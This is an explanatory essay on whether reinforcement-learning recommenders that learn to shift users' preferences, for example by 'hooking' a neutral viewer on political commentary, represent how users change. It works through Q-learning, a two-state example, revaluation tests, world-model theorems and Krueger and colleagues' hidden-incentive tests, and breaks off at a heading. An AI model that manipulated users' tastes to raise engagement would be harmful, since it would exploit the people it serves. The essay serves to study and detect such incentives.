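# Do model-free recommenders that learn to shift users represent how users change?

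## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts, articles or products to show a person. Recommenders have traditionally ranked items by how likely the person is to click on them now. A growing number use reinforcement learning, which covers methods that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. When the reward is clicks, such a recommender is trained to maximize a person's total future clicks.

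Suppose a video site has a user who enjoys cooking videos and usually skips political commentary. Suppose also that people who see enough commentary tend to acquire a taste for it, and then click far more often than they ever clicked on cooking. A recommender that learns from long-run clicks can then score higher by showing commentary that the user will skip today. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons why some tastes might produce more engagement than others: the site may have more content that suits them, and people may engage more when their tastes are strong. They added that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

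A human editor who deliberately shifted an audience in this way would know something about it, such as that a particular viewer is open to persuasion and that a few weeks of commentary will persuade them. A recommender's behaviour alone does not establish that it has the same knowledge. The question is what a system must contain to shift its users like this. It might hold an estimate of the user's present condition, a rule for how users change, or only a score for each recommendation.

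### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Researchers usually set the problem out as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choices whose effects carry over into later choices. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for recommenders at web scale, has the standard form. At each step the system faces a situation $s$, takes an action $a$ (it shows an item), receives a reward $r$ (a number computed from the user's feedback) and arrives in a new situation $s'$. The rule that picks an action in each situation is the policy. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected return, which is the sum of rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

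$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that a discount factor of $1 - 1/T$ corresponds to a horizon of roughly $T$ steps, so $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a horizon of about a hundred recommendations. At $\gamma = 0$ the learner is myopic, and only the immediate reward counts.

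The action value, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing well from then on. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After each step it revises one stored number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the revision. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the highest value currently estimated for the situation that followed.

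An example with invented numbers shows how this favours commentary. Suppose the stored value of showing commentary to the cooking fan is 0.2. The user skips the video, so the reward is 0, but the best stored value in the next situation is 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the entry rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × (0 + 4.5 − 0.2) = 0.63, even though the recommendation brought no reward. With $\gamma = 0$, the entry falls to 0.18. Over many repetitions, recommendations get credit for the clicks that come after them. The update never computes what the user will do next, because it takes the next situation from experience and needs only the best value stored for it.

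Real recommenders face too many situations for a table, so engineers use a neural network that estimates the value of each action from a description of the situation, and they adjust its weights to shrink the same gap. Policy-gradient methods, the main alternative, directly adjust the policy's parameters to make actions followed by high returns more probable. Many of them also learn a value estimate, but they use it to make the adjustments less noisy, not to choose actions.

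### The part of the user that the system does not see

Recommender research uses the word "state" loosely. In *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025), as is usual in this literature, the user's state is the output of an encoder, a network that turns a person's history of interactions with items into a list of numbers. *Fairness Begins with State* (2026) argues that a state built from this history misrepresents what the person prefers, because people can click only on what the system showed them and popular items attract clicks for being popular.

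The user state is whatever about a user determines how they will respond now and later, such as interests or susceptibility to a kind of content. Carroll and colleagues write it as $z_t$, with the user's preferences as one component. The user dynamics are the rule by which a recommendation changes that state. This rule, $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and what the system showed. In their setup, the policy receives only the record of past recommendations and choices, and has no access to the user state or the dynamics.

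A system can at best use that record to form a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed so far. Suppose half of all users are receptive to commentary, and that receptive users click on a commentary video 40% of the time while the others click 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one click raises the probability that a user is receptive from 0.5 to 0.8. If the state also changes, each update must first predict how the last action changed it and then correct that prediction with the new observation, as Murphy explains. Exact beliefs are infeasible to compute in most problems of nontrivial size. A common substitute is a recurrent network, which carries some of its hidden activations (the internal numbers it computes between input and output) from one step to the next. Those numbers summarise the past, but the network is not explicitly trained to make them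 a probability distribution.

When a recommender influences users, it also changes the data it learns from. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own outputs. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Inflammatory content may drive moderate people off the site, which changes the audience without changing anyone's tastes. It may also change what a given person likes, as in the commentary example. The shift need not be harmful. A collision warning is meant to make crashes rarer, and when it works, it changes its own data.

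Krueger and colleagues also separate three claims about incentives. An incentive to shift users is present if shifting them would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, that learner would pick up the behaviour at better than chance rates. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. A present incentive may stay hidden from a myopic recommender, because later rewards do not enter the recommender's objective. All three claims concern scores and behaviour, and recommenders with very different internal mechanisms could pursue the same incentive.

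### What "model-free" describes

Q-learning and policy-gradient methods are model-free. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) gives the standard definitions. A model-free method learns a controller without learning a model, while a model-based method learns a model and derives the controller from it. The model consists of the transition probabilities and the reward function. A model-based recommender would learn to predict how users respond to and change under each recommendation, then use those predictions to choose what to show.

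*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of human and animal decision-making, describes how model-based and model-free control choose actions. Model-based control builds a tree of possible future situations and actions, adds up the rewards along each branch and picks the best action. Model-free control instead looks up a cached value, meaning an action value stored from past experience. The lookup is quick, but the cached value does not record which outcomes made it high, and only further experience can correct it.

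The review's contrast fits a lookup table well but a large neural network less securely, because "model-free" only means that engineers train the network without a separate component for predicting what happens next. The label doesn't specify what the network's weights come to compute as it learns to estimate values accurately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point to reports of map-like representations inside model-free navigation agents, and *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that have no explicit world model.

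For one class of agent, a model is unavoidable. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal as input, where a goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals. Suppose that on every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Then the agent's policy alone determines each transition probability $P$ of its environment with an error of at most

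$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With 51 sub-goals and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound for a transition of probability 0.5 is about 0.11. The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and recording which alternative it pursues, since a competent agent's choice shows which one is more likely to succeed. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent was trained, so it covers model-free agents too. Richens and colleagues also proved that the policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities if the agent is optimal only at goals to be reached on the next step.

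The theorem does not cover a recommender that maximises clicks, because such a system has only one goal and cannot observe the user's state, while the proof requires many goals and a fully observed environment. Richens and colleagues also stress that they show the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The result makes it unsafe to assume that a model-free system has no model, but finding out whether a particular recommender has one requires examining that recommender.

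### Four things a policy might do

When people talk about a system "modelling its users", they tend to merge four possibilities. We separate them below to make clear what to look for.

| What the policy does | In the video example |
|---|---|
| Stores action values only | It has a high number for "show commentary" after a history of cooking clicks, and nothing else that bears on the user |
| Encodes the user's current state | Its activations also carry an estimate of how receptive to commentary this user is now |
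| Encodes the user dynamics | It also carries information about how showing commentary would change that receptiveness |
| Consults the dynamics when choosing | It predicts the change and picks the recommendation because of the prediction |

All four policies could show the same video to the same person, so the choice of video doesn't show whether a policy represents the user's state. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every board position in noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of move sequences, and argue that it would be unhelpful to say that the program had a model of the game. To find out whether a network encodes the user's state, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a chosen quantity from the network's hidden activations. But a probe can succeed even when the network has only passed along information from its input. If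 the input is a list of clicks, for example, an equally simple classifier might read the user's interests directly from the list. Li and colleagues therefore count a representation as learned only if no comparably simple function of the input can recover the same quantity.

A network can represent a user's current state without representing how that state changes. For example, it may encode that a user is wavering but not what three more videos would do. Li and colleagues limit their definition to the representation of states and leave the effects of actions for later work, while Richens and colleagues reserve "world model" for something that predicts the next state. The two kinds of representation overlap when the user's state is hidden and changing. Tracking it accurately then depends on how the last recommendation changed the user, so some of the dynamics must be built into how the network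 updates. But a network could apply that knowledge only to recommendations it has already made. Comparing recommendations it has not yet made is a further ability, which a probe for the current state would not detect.

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. A probe might find the information in one group of activations while the output depends entirely on another. Researchers test for this with an intervention, in which they change the activations directly and see whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Fixing that unit at one value made the network write positive text and fixing it at another made the text negative, so the unit did affect the output.

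Animal psychology uses a revaluation test to check whether an animal consults the dynamics it has encoded when it chooses. The test changes the value of a later outcome and checks whether earlier choices change without retraining. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the classic version. An animal learns to press two levers for two flavours of pellet. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness away from the levers, and afterwards offer the levers again without delivering any pellets. An animal that anticipates the outcome now favours the lever for the other flavour. An animal that relies on cached values presses the levers as before, because it has had no bad experience of pressing either one. The equivalent test for a recommender would be to declare that clicks on commentary no longer count, and see whether it immediately stops showing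 the videos that cultivate a taste for commentary. That requires some way to tell the system about the change, which an ordinary Q-network lacks.

Less direct behavioural tests can give the wrong answer. Akam and colleagues simulated a task in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places, and the place that gives more reward switches from time to time. An agent that planned with a model was rewarded on about 65% of trials, compared with 59% for a simple model-free learner. Another agent inferred from recent rewards which place was currently better and used a fixed rule to choose based on that estimate. It behaved much like the planner, although it never looked ahead. Similarly, a recommender that estimates how receptive a user has become and responds by a fixed rule could be mistaken for one that predicts the effects of its recommendations.

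The difference matters for a proposal in AI safety. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urged caution about designs for advanced AI that rely on models of humans, meaning information inside a system that predicts how people think, choose or change. One hope behind the proposal is that a system that has learned little about people will be less likely to manipulate them. If stored action values are enough to shift users, that hope is weaker than it looks, because a system can influence users without a model of them. And if model-free training can produce a model of humans that nobody specified, designers cannot keep one out simply by leaving it out of the design.

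## A two-state user worked by hand: what stored action values contain

A user with two possible states is enough to show what a table of action values contains and what it lacks. The user is either neutral or hooked, and the recommender can see which before choosing one of two items to show. Users in either state click item A 50% of the time, and seeing it doesn't change them. A neutral user clicks item B only 20% of the time, but each showing has a 50% chance of hooking them. A hooked user clicks B 90% of the time and stays hooked. Each click earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The numbers are invented.

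### Why the learner hooks the user

For the hooked user, showing B forever earns 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Showing A once and then going back to B earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, so B is the better choice.

For the neutral user, let $x$ be the value of showing B, and suppose for the moment that B is the best choice here too. One showing earns 0.2 on average. Half the time it leads to a hooked user, worth 9, and half the time to a user who is still neutral, worth $x$:

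$$x = 0.2 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 9 + 0.5\,x)$$

This gives $x = 7.73$. Showing A once instead gives a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 7.73 = 7.45, which confirms that B is better.

| Stored action values | Show A | Show B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral user | 7.45 | 7.73 |
| Hooked user | 8.60 | 9.00 |

Q-learning approaches these four numbers if it keeps trying both items in both states and gradually lowers its learning rate. It never estimates the 0.5, which affects the table only through how often neutral users become hooked at the next step.

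Each time the recommender shows B to a neutral user, it gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than if it had shown A. It takes two showings on average to hook a user, and each later recommendation gets 0.4 more clicks than A would have gotten from a neutral user. Showing B therefore yields more total discounted clicks whenever the discount factor is above 0.6. At a discount factor of 0, the stored values for a neutral user are just the click rates, 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so the learner shows A.

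The far-sighted learner shows B to everyone, so deleting the user's state from its policy's input would not change any recommendation. The myopic learner shows A to neutral users and B to hooked ones, so its policy needs the user's state as input. In this example, the policy that changes users therefore uses less information about them than the policy that leaves them as they are.

### Changing what a hooked user is worth

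Now suppose hooked users grow tired of B and click it only 10% of the time. The learner gets new experience only with hooked users, and enough of it for the hooked row to settle. A is now the better item to show a hooked user, with a value of 5.0 against 4.6 for B. The neutral row stays at 7.45 for A and 7.73 for B, because the learner has no new experience with neutral users. It therefore keeps recommending B to neutral users and hooking them, even though this no longer increases clicks.

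A planner that had learned the hooking probability would recalculate the value of each action for a neutral user. Both kinds of user are now worth 5.0, so A is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.0 and B is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. The planner would switch to A without seeing another neutral user.

The cached learner can correct itself only by showing B to more neutral users. With a learning rate of 0.1 and updates of average size, the entry for B falls below the entry for A after two showings. But the entry for A is also too high, because it was calculated as if the learner would return to B later, and as it drops, the learner goes back to B. The learner shows B about thirty more times in all before it settles on A, and half of those showings hook a user.

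The test comes from an old dispute in psychology. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts how Edward Tolman opposed the stimulus-response theorists, who likened a rat learning a maze to a telephone switchboard connecting incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman held that the rat learned something more like a map. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, trace the logic of modern tests to Tolman's maze experiments, two of which they simulate. In one, an agent explores a maze without reward, learns where a reward has appeared, and must then take the shortest path to it. In the other, a barrier blocks a familiar route. Russek and colleagues stress that planners and cached learners are predicted to differ in kind rather than in learning speed, since a planner can choose correctly on the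 first trial.

*Investigating habits* describes an early version, by Adams, of the lever-pressing test explained earlier. Animals passed it if they had not practised far beyond learning the task. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that Adams also found that animals kept pressing after much longer training. An animal can therefore fail the test after long practice when it would have passed earlier, and the failure doesn't establish that it has forgotten what the lever delivers.

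van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the test for reinforcement learners. Their simplest world is a grid of 25 by 4 squares with a goal at each end. During training one goal pays 4 and the other pays 2. The experimenters then cut the first goal's reward from 4 to 1 and let the learner gather new experience only near that goal, behind a one-way passage that keeps it from wandering back. (Permanent hooking does the same job in the two-state example.) Finally they start the learner in the middle of the grid and count how much more training it needs before it reliably heads for the other goal. The count weights each training step by the share of test runs that still fail.

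Q-learning scored about 39,500 on this measure. A planner that learned a table of transitions and rewards and recomputed all its values from them scored 0. It still scored 0 when the experimenters added an irrelevant detail that gave it five times as many states, or when they cut its learning speed to a tenth.

### How the test can mislead

A learner can pass the test without a model of single steps by storing a successor representation. This records, separately from the rewards, how often each situation will follow from the present one, discounted over time. For a user who starts neutral under the old policy of always showing B, the counts are 1.82 showings while neutral and 8.18 while hooked. When clicks on B by hooked users drop to 10%, the learner multiplies its old counts by the new rewards and gets 1.18 for B and 1.56 for A. It therefore switches to A, as the planner does, although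 both values are far too low because the old counts come from a policy that keeps showing B to hooked users.

Suppose instead that hooked users click B as often as ever but then leave the site for good. The planner's values for a neutral user are again 5.0 for A and 4.7 for B. The successor representation still contains 8.18 future showings to a hooked user, so the learner keeps showing B. Experiments with people use the same two kinds of change. In a task described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, participants learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. The experimenters then swap either the rewards or the third pictures, show only the later parts of the sequences, and ask which starting picture the participant prefers. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that people also have trouble when the transitions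 change.

A learner can also pass by using replay. Many learners keep a record of past experience and continue to update from it. If the record contains a neutral user who became hooked, replaying that step after the change updates the neutral row using the lower value of hooked users. Russek and colleagues explain that with enough replay, cached values can come to match a planner's. Replaying old records of hooked users would work against this, because in those records they still click B 90% of the time.

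These cases weaken van Seijen and colleagues' original claim that their measure could uniquely identify model-based behaviour. A follow-up, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), treats a score of 0 as evidence that a method adapts to a local change and concludes that the score otherwise reveals little about model-based learning.

Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a learner may have a model but use it poorly. One of van Seijen and colleagues' learners had a model but used it only to revise the value of its current position at each step. With a state description ten times larger than necessary, it scored about 15,700, slightly worse than the 14,900 of the best purely model-free method (lower scores are better).

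A learner can also fail to adjust because it never registered the change. In one well-known experiment, people who had practised for three days kept pressing a key for a food they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day's practice slowed down. Three later studies could not reproduce the difference. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that some participants still wanted the food. They replaced it with money, so that participants lost money by pressing the wrong key. Most of their 107 students adjusted after either amount of practice, and those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. An experimenter can easily run the equivalent check on a recommender by confirming, before testing it on neutral users, that its stored value for showing B to hooked users has fallen from 9.0 to about 4.6.

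### Reading the hooking probability out of the table

The cached learner fails the test, but its original table does contain the hooking probability in a sense. Imagine an outsider who knows the click rates and the discount factor, and who gets to see the four stored values. Let $p$ be the unknown chance that one showing of B hooks a neutral user. The stored values have to satisfy

$$7.73 = 0.2 + 0.9\,\big[\,9p + 7.73\,(1-p)\,\big]$$

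Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.9 gives 8.36 for the average value of the next situation. This is halfway between 7.73 and 9, so $p = 0.5$. The same method recovers the transition probabilities from the other three entries. For example, the entry for showing A to a neutral user implies that A never hooks them.

*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) gives the general method for environments in which each action has one certain outcome. The outsider subtracts the reward from the action value, divides by the discount factor, and finds the state whose value matches the result. In a small test with values computed to high precision, this identified the next state correctly for every state and action. The method fails when two states have the same value. If all values differ by more than $\delta$, it tolerates errors in the stored values of up to $\delta/(2/\gamma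 + 2)$, so it tolerates larger errors when the learner has a longer horizon.

The two-state user shows how easily stored action values can lose information about how users change. A myopic learner stores 0.2 for showing B to a neutral user whatever the hooking probability is, so its table contains no information about that probability. Neither does the table of a far-sighted learner that has fully adjusted to the tired users. Neutral and hooked users are then both worth 5.0, so showing B to a neutral user is worth 4.7 whether it hooks everybody or nobody.

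Halfway through the revaluation test, the hooked row has been relearned and the neutral row has not. An outsider who repeats the calculation on this table, with a hooked user worth 5.0, gets an impossible hooking probability of −0.23. The 0.5 was stored as a relation between entries, not in any single entry. That relation held while the whole table was consistent, and relearning only one row broke it.

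With more than two states, one table of action values can also fit different sets of transition probabilities. A third kind of user, the curious, might click B 83.6% of the time and stay curious, which would make them worth 8.36. The outsider again finds that the state after B is worth 8.36 on average. This would be true whether B hooked half of all neutral users or made all of them curious. With $n$ states, each action in each state has $n - 1$ unknown probabilities, and one table of values gives only one equation for them.

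Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that differ in this way but produce the same value updates. Requiring the updates to match for another value function rules out more of these models, unless that function is a weighted sum of the ones already included. Once there are as many independent value functions as states, only the true transition probabilities remain. They aimed to show that a system with limited capacity can use a simpler model from the matching set and perform just as well on the tasks it was built for.

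A planner with a false model can do worse when the task changes. If its model wrongly predicts that B makes everyone curious, it would make the same recommendations as a planner with the true model until hooked users grew tired of B. It would then keep showing B, because its model predicts that no one becomes hooked. Revaluation can therefore reveal a wrong model as well as a missing one.

Learning values for other goals can supply extra equations. In *World Value Functions* (2022), an agent learned values for reaching many different places in a set of rooms, and the researchers combined these values to solve for the transitions. Some inferred moves were wrong where the values were not yet close to optimal, but the researchers could still infer the dynamics by considering only neighbouring squares as possible next states. Likewise, a recommender that stored separate values for clicks, purchases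 and return visits would give an outsider three equations per action, instead of the one it would give if it stored a single value for a fixed mixture of the three.

### Recovering a model from choices alone

An outsider who sees only the recommendations learns much less. For a neutral user, B is better than A whenever the hooking probability is above 1/12, or about 0.083. An outsider who sees B recommended can therefore infer only that the probability is between 0.083 and 1. Repeating the query for a neutral user gives B again, which doesn't narrow the range.

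The theorem by Richens and colleagues gets around this by using the agent's choices across many different goals. Suppose B is shown ten times to neutral users. The outsider gives the agent a goal with two alternatives: either at most $r$ of the showings hook the user, or more than $r$ do. The agent's first action commits it to one alternative. If the true probability of hooking a user is 0.5, "more than 4" comes true 62% of the time and "more than 5" only 38%. An agent that is good at such goals therefore switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" when $r$ goes from 4 to 5, and the outsider can infer from this that the probability is near one half. More showings give a more precise estimate.

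Beyond the conditions given earlier, the theorem also assumes a finite number of states, constant transition probabilities, at least two actions, and an agent that chooses without randomness and can get from any state to any other. As stated, it requires a success rate of at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable on every goal of up to $n$ sub-goals, but the proof uses only $n$ of those goals. In experiments by Richens and colleagues with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed some goals completely, which violates the success-rate condition, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

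Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the conditions. The agent may choose at random, and it may have only indirect observations of the state. If $\delta$ is below one half and the agent is competent at goals of $2n+1$ sub-goals, the outsider can recover each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

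$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{n}L} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For a probability of 0.5, with 51 sub-goals and $\delta = 0.1$, this comes to about 0.19, compared with 0.11 under the original theorem. The limit is one half because an agent can reach half the best success rate on either-or goals by tossing a coin, which reveals nothing. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes also proved a faster rate, with the error shrinking like $\log n/n$, using goals that offer only a choice between two sequences of sub-goals.

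The extension to hidden states may not cover recommenders, because it depends on how the goals are worded. The goals refer to the true state, which the agent never sees, so it can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. They also have no deadline, so an agent that acts at random will eventually produce the required trials, and it only has to get its first choice between the alternatives right. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the result false, and that an agent judged only on what it observes may not need to know the transition probabilities. Both points apply to a recommender trained on clicks with a discount factor, since clicks are observations and discounting penalizes delay.

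Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, questioned the requirement of uniform competence. They proved that if an agent's choice depends only on the current state and the goal, and it is anything less than optimal, then for any $\delta$ below 1 there is some sufficiently long goal on which it misses the required success rate. Their alternative takes one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. Where the agent does well on such goals, the error is at most

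$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

With the same figures as before, this is about 0.04. But whoever runs the procedure must already know the transition probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions qualify. An auditor who wanted to learn from a recommender how often B hooks people would have to measure that frequency first. Lu and colleagues also proved that where an agent is not competent, someone can construct a false world in which its behaviour would count as competent. It is therefore unsafe to infer what a recommender must have assumed about people from what it does.

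The click-trained table includes the user's state, but it has only one goal, and as noted earlier, the original theorem does not cover single-goal recommenders. Hooking is also permanent, so a hooked user never returns to neutral for another trial. Replacing each hooked user with a new neutral one would allow more trials, but the table would still have only one goal.

Giving the recommender more goals would require a different system, one that takes a description of what to maximise as input. Suppose an operator could set the value of each showing of A, replacing its click rate of 0.5. A good recommender would keep trying to hook neutral users until that value passed 0.77, then switch to A. An outsider who saw the switch could calculate that the hooking probability was 0.5. The table has no such input, so someone would have to retrain it for each value, and the information about users would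 then come from the retraining.

Richens and colleagues dispute the common reading of the 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which is often said to prove that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. They argue that the theorem shows only that the best policy is deterministic, and that such a policy could give the same action in every state, as "Show B to everyone" does.

### When a network has a world model

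Whether the table contains a "world model" depends partly on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. Richens and colleagues use the term for an approximation to the transition probabilities. Under their definition, the converged table determines a world model for the two-state user, given the click rates and the discount factor.

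Li and colleagues set out a definition for neural networks that concerns states only. Let $w$ be a condition of the world and $\alpha(w)$ the data that the network receives about it. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the data into hidden activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, $g$ and $\varphi$, such that

$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w)$$

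Here $\varphi$ is a simplified description of the world, such as "this user is hooked", and $g$ reads the same description from the activations. Both must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, and $g$ is often linear. Without that restriction almost anything would qualify, because a sufficiently complicated $g$ could compute the description itself. In practice the two sides need to agree only approximately, and Li and colleagues allow that a network may combine a partial world model with assorted rules of thumb.

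They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model learned if no equally simple function could read it from the input, and emergent if no simple function could read it from the output either. The two-state user fails both conditions. The input includes whether the user is hooked, and the state can also be read from the output, since values near 9 mean hooked and values below 8 mean neutral. A probe could recover the user's state perfectly from a network trained on this user, but that would not be evidence of a learned world model. The definition becomes informative when a network has to work out the state from a history of observations, as the recurrent maze-solvers discussed below do.

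The representation must also affect what the network does. The table shows the difference between information that can be recovered and information that is used. If an experimenter changes the value of hooked users from 9 to 5, the recommendation for a neutral user stays the same, because the lookup reads only the neutral row. The same change inside a planner alters the recommendation immediately. The outsider's 0.5 was information about users, but the outsider supplied the equation, the rewards and the list of possible states, and the recommender never did the calculation.

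Richens and colleagues raise a related doubt about probes trained on labelled examples, which can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. They concede that probes have an advantage when an agent has learned how its world works but plans badly, because its activations would then show knowledge that its choices don't. A large network trained by the same model-free rule as the table might contain nothing more than the table does, or it might look ahead, as researchers have found in a network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

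## Learners with no view of the user: the 2020 tests for hidden incentives

The table of action values for the two-state user had a row for each kind of user. The learners in the tests that Krueger and colleagues published in 2020 had no such rows, because they received no information about the condition that their actions changed. Some still learned to change it, even though this lowered their immediate score.

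The tests build on the earlier distinction between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. Observing a large recommender can show only whether it pursues an incentive. If it doesn't, the training method may have hidden the incentive, but the network may also have been too small, or the training too short or unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed "unit tests", problems so easy that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should also pursue it. Each test offers an intended way to score well and a second way that works by changing what the learner will face later, and a learner that uses the second way fails.

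### Two problems with nothing to observe

The first test is a prediction problem without inputs. At every step the learner outputs two numbers, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, as guesses at two random targets that both average zero. The second target always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of $\sigma^2$ while a hidden switch is on, and is 0 while the switch is off. The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for the current step is zero for both. But whenever $\hat y_2$ is above 0.5, the switch is off at the next step, which makes the first target perfectly predictable then.

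A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second target from 1 to about 1.25, but it also removes an expected error of $\sigma^2$ from the next step. It therefore lowers total error in the long run whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. A recommender would be doing the same if it predicted today's clicks slightly worse to make users easier to predict tomorrow. The learner here consists only of the two guesses, which gradient descent adjusts to reduce the current error. The current error on the first target doesn't depend on the current value of $\hat y_2$, so gradient descent doesn't raise $\hat y_2$ to reduce that error.

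The second test uses reinforcement learning. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous action:

| Reward now | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

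Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. In the video example, cooperating means showing commentary that the user will skip today.

The hidden state is the previous action, and the learner observes nothing. Its policy is a single number $\theta$, which determines its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, at a discount factor of 0, so it should defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test. With gradient training alone, the learners in both tests almost never failed.

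### What changes when training selects among learners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) had introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers otherwise have to choose. The method trains many networks in parallel. Periodically, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a poorly performing network with those of a better one, randomly alters the copied hyperparameters, and resumes ordinary training. The score used to select which networks to copy can differ from the quantity that gradient descent improves. Jaderberg and colleagues liken this part of the method to a genetic algorithm.

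In Krueger and colleagues' version, copies of the best 20% of learners replace the worst 20% after a fixed number of training steps, called the interval. Each learner's score is its loss or reward on only the last step of the interval, not a total over time. The reward and the discount factor were left unchanged.

In the second test, gradient descent compares defecting with cooperating given the learner's last action, and defecting always gets the higher reward. Selection instead compares whole learners, each in the situation that its own last action created. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability $q$ has an expected reward of $(q-1)/2$ on the step that counts, so learners that cooperate more often score higher on average. But a single reward is a noisy measure, because the highest score, 1/2, goes to a learner that cooperated on one step and defected on the next.

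Krueger and colleagues give an example of why a defecting learner need not take over. Five learners all cooperate and earn 0, with selection after every step and no other training. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so another learner copies it. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because it also defected on the previous step. The original now has the lowest reward of the five, so it copies the defecting policy back from the learner that copied it. Krueger and colleagues stop there and describe the pattern as a repeating cycle. If the same rules continue, both defectors earn −1/2 on the next step while the three cooperators earn 0, and within a few more steps all five are cooperating again.

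Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Failures became more common as the population grew and the interval shortened, but selection had this effect only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough. Shorter intervals let selection act more often, and larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for it to copy. The starting values of $\theta$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution, so about 1.4% of learners cooperate more than 90% of the time before any training. A population of 10 has a 13% chance of containing at least one such learner, and a population of 100 has a 76% chance. A population of 1,000 contains about fourteen on average.

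Selection produced cooperation even when it took place after every step, which optimisation over a longer period cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms, including this one, and tested each in a separate control experiment. To test optimisation over a longer period, they replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. The second mechanism was a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its reward tends to be higher. To isolate this mechanism, they used a learner with no selection.

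### Q-learning at a discount factor of 0

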